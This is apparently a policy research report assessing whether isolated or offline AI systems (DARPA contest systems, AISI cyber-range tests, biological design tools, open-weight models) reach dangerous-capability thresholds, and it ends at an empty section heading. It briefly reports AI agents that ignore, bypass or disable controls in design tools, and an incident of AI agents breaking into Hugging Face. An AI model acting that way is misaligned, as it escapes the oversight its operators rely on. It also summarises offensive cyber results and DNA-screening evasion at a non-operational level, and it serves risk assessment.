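The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge were not isolated in the sense used in this report, because they relied mostly on outside computing power and services. DARPA restricted their internet access to the competition's own interface, the resources needed to build the projects, and commercial language models approved by the organisers. All seven teams paid for models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and together the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on rented cloud computing and $50,000 on the models.

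The systems can fairly be described as partly isolated. They could not browse the web for published accounts of flaws or rent extra computers elsewhere, and DARPA threatened to disqualify competing teams that tried to get around the restrictions or tampered with the infrastructure. Kim and colleagues write that the isolation "ensured fair competition".

Kim and colleagues reserved capacity on Claude Opus 4, an approved model that Anthropic was already treating as above its lower weapons threshold. That threshold was unrelated to the task, and the restrictions applied to the team's system, not to the model. Opus 4 was a commercial service outside the contest's firewall, open to Anthropic's other customers, so it was not an isolated deployment and is not a counterexample.

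DARPA had four of the seven systems released as open-source software on the day it announced the winner, and the other three were to follow. This is the best evidence of how DARPA saw the danger, because it would probably not have released the systems if it had isolated them for containment.

### How the contest systems compare with the cyber thresholds

No developer assessed either contest's systems against a safety framework, so their formal standing is "not assessed". The 2016 machines predate the first such framework by seven years. The table compares what the systems demonstrated with each clause of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds.

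| Clause | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| High: automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target | Not shown. The scoring system ran the exploits | Not shown. The task ended with a crash and a patch |
| High: automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Partly. The machines wrote exploits, but for invented software | Partly. The systems found flaws in real software, but did not exploit them |
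| Critical: write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems | Not shown. The targets existed only in the contest | Not shown. The systems found real zero-days but wrote no exploits |
| Critical: carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Not shown. The organisers fixed the task | Not shown. The organisers fixed the task |

Both sets of systems worked without human intervention, which fully meets one demanding and explicit requirement of the Critical threshold. But working alone matters much less when someone else has chosen the target, prepared the harness and defined success.

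Each contest tested half of the clause on finding and exploiting flaws. The 2016 machines exploited flaws in programs with no real-world importance, while the 2025 systems found flaws in important programs but did not go on to exploit them. Together, these results don't show that automated systems were close to High by 2025, because exploiting a flaw on DECREE, which has only seven system calls, is far easier than exploiting one on a modern operating system with layers of defences. Some of the flaws that the 2025 systems proved also only made a program hang, and such flaws may be no use for taking control of anything.

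The 2025 systems produced no exploits, but DARPA did not ask for any, so this does not prove that they couldn't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the systems' designs to generate exploits. Still, the systems relied on commercial models from mid-2025, and OpenAI did not apply its High safeguards for cybersecurity to any model until February 2026. The 2025 systems were probably still below High, though much closer to it than the 2016 machines, which were far below it.

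### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's tests come closer to the clauses about whole attacks. The institute had been giving models capture-the-flag tasks, in which they must break into a prepared target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds on 73% of them. But each task tests a specific skill on its own, while real attacks, as AISI points out, chain together dozens of steps across many machines.

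The institute therefore built a range, a closed network of simulated computers on which people or programs can practise attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that humans would need about 20 hours. There is also a second range, Cooling Tower.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
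|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps measures partial progress, unlike the completion rates. Getting halfway through the range takes a lot of skilled work but doesn't give an attacker the whole network. Finishing the range even once shows that the model can sustain a long attack without losing track of it, which neither DARPA contest tested.

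The improvement from 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap at least this wide by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had completed that range before. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimates of what frontier models can do, so a threshold rating given at release may go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have now saturated the institute's tests, which will make stronger models harder to measure this way.

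These results are much closer to the High threshold than anything from the DARPA contests, because a model that completes The Last Ones has automated an entire operation. It is less clear whether the target was "reasonably well-defended", because a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and respond, which a list of steps does not capture. The Critical threshold is further off, because the range gives the model a prepared network and does not require it to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

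The developers' ratings support the same conclusion. OpenAI applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so GPT-5.5, which came between them, very probably belongs at High too. Mythos Preview did at least as well on the test ranges, but like Opus 5.5 it is "not assessed" in cybersecurity.

These tests used highly capable models in a closed environment, but only the range was sealed. Its computers belonged to no real company, and an attack on them harmed nobody. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had also given the later version of Mythos Preview to its partners, who could use it for their own work while AISI was testing it. The test therefore did not make Mythos Preview an isolated deployment, regardless of how AISI connected it to the range. A closed range also does not guarantee containment, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

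AISI uses simulated targets mainly for measurement. Every model has to face the same network for the scores to be comparable, so AISI needed that network as much for Opus 4.6, which on average got halfway, as for Mythos Preview, which took it over. AISI also has a safety reason, because it could not let a model attack a real company to see how far it got. The same is true of human trainees, who also practise on ranges.

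## Biological design tools run on local machines

DARPA deliberately took its contest machines off the internet, whereas biological design tools can run offline because they need nothing from a network once a laboratory has downloaded them. Biologists use these models, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones.

Isolation does little to limit the harm from a design tool, because anyone with access to the machine can copy a design and take it to a laboratory. The same is true of advice from a chatbot running on a laptop. The harm depends on how good the designs are and who can use them.

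### What the tools take in and produce

Unlike chatbots, which work in ordinary language, biological design tools usually work in the notation of molecules. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024, and found that nearly half engineer proteins or design small molecules such as drugs. In a typical protein task, the user specifies a site on a target protein, and the tool generates a chain of amino acids that should fold into a new protein and bind there. ESM3, a protein model with a downloadable version, can also redesign existing proteins.

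Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) describes Evo 2, a DNA model the nonprofit developed with NVIDIA and several universities and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes. According to NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b*, a user enters a stretch of DNA, with an optional label for the kind of organism, and the model returns another stretch. Researchers can also use it to interpret existing genes. In a test on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease.

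Training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, but running it takes far less computing power. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Support Matrix for Evo 2 NIM* lists a minimum of two H100s, or one H200, which has more memory, for the full version with 40 billion parameters. A version with 7 billion parameters runs on a single 48 GB workstation card, and neither version needs more than 110 GB of disk space. Most biological models are smaller still, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. Many models of that size would fit on a good desktop computer.

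Arc released Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and the model's software package installs on the user's own machine. A laboratory can then disconnect the machine without losing any of the model's abilities. Only about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's survey, roughly 275, have open weights. Many more have public code but no public weights, so a user would have to retrain them before running them.

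Open weights make it possible to run a tool offline, but they don't show that people do. Evo 2 also has a web interface, and some of its users may never download it. People who do run design tools offline probably do so for cost, convenience or to keep unpublished work secret. They are unlikely to be trying to contain the tool, because a program that only returns a string of letters can't affect the outside world by itself. The tools also aren't sealed off, since people take the results away.

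### Why frontier frameworks do not reach them

Frontier frameworks cover only the models of the companies that write them, and most design tools come from elsewhere. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, but that group includes frontier language models, which frameworks already cover. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that frontier developers are not positioned to monitor the wider ecosystem of biological tools.

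OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds also assume a different kind of system, one that can help people with only basic technical training. A design tool on its own offers them very little. It can't explain a laboratory method or work out why an experiment failed. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users often need expertise to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical output.

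OpenAI's Critical threshold is a closer match, because a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raises a similar concern that some tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower skill barriers. A design tool could in principle meet OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI applies its framework to its own models and has no reason to test a university's tool.

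The usual safeguards are also poorly suited to tools that run locally. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) notes that existing AI governance concentrates on measures such as content filters and refusals. A company can make every request pass through a filter on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded a tool can leave the filter out.

A US executive order of October 2023 introduced a rule for these tools that lasted about fifteen months. Developers who used more than 10²³ computing operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences had to report to the federal government on their cybersecurity, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously) and other risk management, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The threshold was lower than the one for general-purpose models.

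President Trump revoked the order, including its biological threshold, in January 2025. Peppin et al. (2025) note the rescission and add that the European Union's AI Act treats biological risk as something that may arise from general-purpose models. The Act therefore leaves specialised tools in much the same position as the company frameworks do.

Arc announced Evo 2 the month after the revocation. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. Applied to Evo 2's 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters, this gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the old threshold, so its developers would probably have had to report.

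However, the order would have missed many smaller tools, and size may be a poor guide to danger in this field. GovAI says it is unclear how well computing power predicts what a biological tool can do, and Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data. The reporting rule might have covered a large, harmless model but missed a small one trained on unusually dangerous data. It also only required developers to provide information, so even a full report on Evo 2 would not have determined whether the model crossed a capability threshold.

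### Attempts to grade the tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for these tools in September 2025. According to Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, they first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then collected 1,131 tools, 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. They identified 367 with potentially frontier capabilities and narrowed these to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses.

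RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave each finalist a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. It rated 13 of the 57 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they warranted case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

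A Red grade does not necessarily mean that a tool crosses a capability threshold, because the assessment considered how easily people can get a tool as well as what it can do. Under the model-alone reading of a threshold, only the tool's abilities would count. The index was also meant to find tools that deserve closer study. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools, which suggests that the index had not already established what they can do.

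The 23% share of Red tools does not apply to the whole field either, because the finalists were the most advanced tools in the collection. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues also point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalists it assessed, so an outsider can't look up a grade for Evo 2 or ESM3.

Epoch AI's survey asked what developers do about the risk. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had any documented safeguards, 2.5% had a risk assessment from before release, and 2.3% had an evaluation, meaning a test of whether the model could perform a risky task. Frontier language models account for most of these, and separating them out leaves very few biological tools. The counts in this table come from Epoch AI's percentages:

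| | Frontier language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Share with documented safeguards | 95% | 1.4% |
| Number with a risk assessment | about 18 | about 12 |
| Number with a risk-related evaluation | about 19 | about 9 |

About nine of the nearly 1,200 other models have therefore had a documented test for dangerous abilities. The true number may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from published papers and checked by hand only the entries that reported safeguards, so it could have missed safeguards that the language models overlooked. It also knows little about the models that drug companies build for themselves. Even if Epoch AI missed half of the tests, developers would still have tested fewer than 2% of these models.

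RAND is now building the Risk Index Observatory, a successor to the 2025 index. It is meant to find new tools continuously, screen them with the help of a language model, and pass the important ones to expert reviewers. A public website will show summaries, while trusted governments will see the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though it says the result will not be a safety certificate. The observatory should keep the list of worrying tools much more current. It is less certain to produce better evidence of what the tools can do, because the screening starts from technical descriptions of them.

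### What researchers have shown

In 2025, researchers used generative models to write complete genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised the genomes, and the resulting viruses infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory, as Zakaria reports. BlueDot Impact (2025) reports 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates.

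A model can now design an entire working virus, though a simple one. This is probably the best evidence against assuming that all design tools are weak, but it doesn't show that a model could design a virus that makes people ill. A summary of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, describes biological models as limited in predicting how microbes cause disease. The report came out before the phage result, but the two are compatible, because killing bacteria in a dish is much simpler than spreading through a human body and overcoming its defences. According to The Microbiologist, genomes generated with Evo 2 still need extensive experimental validation.

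Many companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI could redesign harmful proteins to evade the screening software while preserving their harmful structures. The software's developers then updated it. A July 2026 retest cited by the Frontier Model Forum found that upgraded software can detect some redesigned and fragmented sequences but will need continual adaptation.

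These results are stronger evidence about the screening than about the design tools. A protein that keeps its shape may still lose its function, and getting an order past screening is only one step towards a weapon. The results matter for policy because a US Senate bill, S.3741, would make screening mandatory. Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports analysts' concern that the bill relies on matching sequences, which may be insufficient if AI can produce dangerous designs that resemble no listed sequence.

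Some developers try to prevent misuse earlier by leaving hazardous data out of training. Arc excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. When researchers prompted the model for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. This is good evidence that the exclusion worked in the version Arc released.

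It is much weaker evidence about what a determined user could get from the model. Epoch AI warns that when a model's weights are public, further training on the missing kind of data can restore the ability. The exclusion is still an obstacle, because someone would need suitable data and the skill to use it. But a test of the released version can't establish that every modified copy lacks the ability, and Arc would have no way of knowing that someone had modified a copy on a private, disconnected machine.

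### Whether agents remove the need for expertise

The case for treating design tools as a limited danger is that a design still requires further work, so the tools are useful mainly to people who already know how to do it. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a forum post calling for more tests of these tools, concedes that they may add little to catastrophic risk if laboratory skill, tacit knowledge and equipment remain high barriers. Harvard's Belfer Center also considers trained staff, laboratories and experimental validation real obstacles, though weakening ones. The randomised trial of novices fits this view, as few completed the laboratory tasks even with a chatbot's help.

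The opposing argument is that a general-purpose model can supply the missing expertise. An AI agent, a language model that can use other software, could select a design tool, operate it and interpret the output for a user who doesn't understand it. The Frontier Model Forum worries that such agents could give novices access to the tools and let experts do more with them.

Lee, Worland and colleagues tested part of this argument at RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). They first asked seven language models, working as agents, which tool would suit a given function, such as designing a protein. Many scored close to 80%. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic design project and left the agent to work out which function it needed.

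Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two tools, ESM3 and a program that predicts whether changes to a virus would help it escape immunity. The agents could do both jobs, but most did so inconsistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or errors in working autonomously. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help. This suggests that an expert's knowledge may not be enough to fix an agent's mistakes, and a novice would be even less likely to notice them.

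SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports stronger results on a different set of computer-based tasks. Frontier agents matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures. Their results were more mixed on tasks that required creativity, and they could not automate the whole process. Teran similarly concludes from the wider evidence that AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

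Agents are therefore lowering the computing barrier much faster than the laboratory barrier. For a complete beginner, the laboratory work is probably still the bigger problem. Trained biologists who have a laboratory but can't program stand to gain the most, because an agent that reliably operates design tools would leave them only with work they already know. So it may stay roughly true that design tools help only experts, even as the number of experts who can use them grows considerably.

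The most capable agents run on their developers' servers, so a design tool that one of them controls has a network connection and is no longer isolated, even if the tool itself runs on a local machine. That connection gives the agent's developer some control over its use. Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed-weight models often declined risky tasks or a content filter blocked them, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. Controls inside the design tool would be less dependable. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. To get an agent's help offline, a user would need an open-weight general model on the same machine.

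If an agent and a design tool together gave a novice dangerous help, the result would count mainly towards the agent's rating, because the design tool would be no more capable than before. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together.

### "Not assessed" or "below"

It is reasonable to guess that a design tool on its own falls below several thresholds. A program that outputs DNA sequences gives a novice almost none of the help that High and CB-1 require. CB-2 requires help with every step up to the release of a weapon, but a design tool helps with only part of the first step.

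The guess is much less safe for the condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold about helping an expert create a new threat. The phage genomes show that models can already contribute to designing new viruses, but the limits on predicting human disease suggest that designing a dangerous one is considerably harder. Neither result measures how much further an expert could get with the best available tool. The forum post makes the same point about catalogues of these models, which record the models' size and safeguards but may not show what someone could do with them.

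These tools as a class should therefore be listed as "not assessed." That includes Evo 2. Its developers are among the few who report a risk assessment and evaluations, but they did not compare the results with a framework's threshold.

Design tools neither contradict nor support the claim that only weak systems get isolated. No developer has declared one above a threshold or treats one as above, and hardly anyone has checked whether they are weak. The 13 Red tools are the obvious ones to check for an exception. If tests showed that one of them met the expert condition in Critical, a system above a threshold might already be running on disconnected machines, isolated by users who weren't trying to contain it.

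## Open-weight models run offline

General-purpose language models can also run on disconnected machines if the developer has published the weights. Open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Z.ai) and MiMo (Xiaomi). They challenge the claim more than biological design tools do, because on some hacking tests the best of them now match closed models that OpenAI has treated as High.

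### Running a model without a connection

The user downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, and a program that loads them into memory and does the calculations. If the machine is air-gapped, someone has to carry both in on a drive. After that, the model works offline, except for features that need a connection, such as web search.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows that an open-weight model can be run without its developer's service. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Those servers were online, but the same files would run on a disconnected machine. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression hadn't seriously reduced the model's performance.

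The strongest open models are far too big for a laptop. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*, and Forkast (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro's weights alone would need 12 NVIDIA H200 processors, which hold 141 GB each, and Kimi K3's would need 20. A server usually holds eight of these processors, so V4-Pro would need two servers and Kimi K3 would need three. Companies, universities and government agencies can afford that, but few individuals can.

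OpenAI built gpt-oss for smaller machines. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one needs about 16 GB, which many laptops have. Small models are weaker than frontier models, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

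### Who runs them offline, and why

Privacy is a common reason for running a model on one's own hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the provider, among the benefits of open weights. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that two American companies released models in October 2026 for businesses to run on their own servers, and that the accountancy firm EY is adapting one of them for financial documents. A privately hosted model is not always isolated, because the company's server may still be connected to the internet.

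The US military has a clearer case. BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, sells a device that runs AI models at classification levels up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. It is meant for places where there is no network or where secrecy forbids one. ExecutiveBiz reports that operators can use cloud models when they have a connection and locally stored models when they don't. The company has not said which models these are, but they may well be open-weight.

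Other people use open models because closed ones refuse to help. When Hugging Face was broken into by OpenAI's agents, it tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes.

Nobody knows how many people run these models offline. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Offline use must be even harder to track, because it produces no traffic to count.

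In all these cases the user, or the user's employer, decides to isolate the model and can end the isolation. The owner of a private machine can do so just by plugging in a cable. The developer has no say, and containment is not a reason for the decision.

### Who checks them against thresholds

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its own framework before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the test. As with Evo 2, anyone could retrain the model after release, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b itself to try to make it as dangerous as it could.

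For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges. The retrained versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either.

This is good evidence for a "below" rating, particularly for offline use, where the model would have no web browser. But OpenAI could only try the training methods it had in 2025, and it can't take the weights back if someone finds a better one.

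The Chinese developers have published nothing comparable. None of the four is among the twelve companies that METR listed as having safety frameworks in December 2025. Z.ai has come closest with GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai acted much as a developer with a threshold might, although it had none. It acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

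The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, download open models and test them. Neither assigns ratings under a company's framework, but both compare open models with closed ones, so a reader can look for an open model that performs like a closed model with a known rating. This evidence is indirect, but it is the best available for most open-weight models.

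### What the official evaluations found

CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models. The evaluations published in the summer of 2026 contain much more information about hacking.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 of its narrow hacking tasks and then The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The comparison also includes ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average on ExploitBench.

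| Model | Release | Closest match on AISI's narrow tasks | The Last Ones, average steps | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 of 32 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | 17 of 32 | 32% |
| Leading US closed models | – | – | 28.5 of 32 | 76.2% |

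None of these evaluations tested a MiMo model.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same network, so Kimi K3 did about as well as a leading closed model from February 2026. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. This falls short of OpenAI's High threshold, which requires a "reasonably well-defended" target.

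Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32% reflects partial progress. The benchmark awards points for each stage of building an attack, from triggering the flaw to making the browser run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks, though that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The leading models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

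Tests by security firms often show a much smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two firms rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High.

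These results are compatible with the official ones. The November test gave each model leads to follow, ran it inside a system built for the job, and did not include Claude or Astra among the closed models. Open models seem to do best when someone has already broken the work into short tasks. They fall further behind when they have to build a complete exploit or sustain a long attack, which is closer to what the cyber thresholds describe.

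In biology, the official evidence is mostly about whether models refuse questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this shows weak safeguards but doesn't establish that the model could help make a weapon.

### How far open models trail closed ones

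Epoch AI puts the general lag of open models at four months on average. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

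"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher actual score, the lag grew to six months.

Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

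AISI's range of four to seven months covers only cybersecurity and is based on two models. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from February on the narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it performed only as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened.

The range somewhat understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. The model trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even at release. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats simulated networks like The Last Ones as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track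 of a long task.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these cyber results. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cybersecurity, where it was similar to Opus 4.6, but by six months overall, where it was similar only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The warning matters even more for biology. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, while Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4. Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as above its lower weapons threshold only two months earlier. These scores don't establish that an open model had reached that level by the summer of 2025, because the index mostly reflects general benchmarks rather than help with weapons, and the margin of error is wider than the difference between the scores. Qwen3-235B is still "not assessed" in biology.

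### Projecting the lag onto the cyber thresholds

Because AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks, applying it to OpenAI's cyber ratings is more reasonable. Adding four and seven months to the date of each rating gives a period in which an open model of similar ability should appear:

| Closed model | Cyber rating | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 5 September 2026 |
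| GPT-6 Astra | Declared Critical, 1 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |

The projection assumes that the lag stays constant as models improve, that open developers keep publishing their best weights, and that a model with similar test scores has the ability the threshold describes. Any doubt about the original rating also applies to the projection. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High as a precaution, so matching it doesn't prove that another model is High.

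The projection looks right for the first period. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. But AISI took its four-month figure from this same comparison, so the match can't count as a successful prediction.

A fairer check uses an estimate made beforehand. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 4 June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be five to seven months behind. By that estimate, an open equivalent of GPT-5.3-Codex would arrive between early July and early September. GLM-5.2 reached that level a few weeks earlier than this on narrow tasks, but not on long attacks. Kimi K3 then reached the level of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 was released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights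 on 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did so.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August 2026, so it matches the closed frontier of January or February 2026.

There is also more direct evidence that GLM-5.3 might be High. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. Because the published fixes revealed the flaws, the study demonstrates exploitation but not discovery, and the relevant clause of High requires both. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have also discovered more than 2,400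 flaws, some in the Linux kernel. If that claim is true, and the models needed little human help, there would be a good case for classifying GLM-5.3 as High.

An open-weight model has probably matched one that OpenAI treats as High. Anyone with a few servers can run it offline, and someone very likely has. This is a weak counterexample to the claim that no isolated deployment crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, because no developer has formally placed these models above one and the people running them offline aren't trying to contain them.

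The second period is much less certain because open models have more improving to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists qualifications, including the absence of human defenders and a misconfigured router that gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But Sol faced the same network, so the difference between High and Critical models is real and large. AISI had already said that its lag figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps closed models made in April 2026, and Astra is another jump since then.

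Outside pressures could also lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter American controls have reduced Chinese companies' access to rented processors and that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases as a result. American developers have also made it harder for others to copy their models' abilities by training on the models' outputs. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, which would move the end of the second period to June 2027.

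Governments may also restrict publication. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. Developers could also decide themselves that a model is too dangerous to publish. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously but is reluctant to withhold weights for long.

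If an open model reaches Astra's level, it will be a far stronger counterexample than GLM-5.3. January 2027 looks like the earliest plausible date, and mid-2027 seems at least as likely.

### Whether running offline makes a model safer

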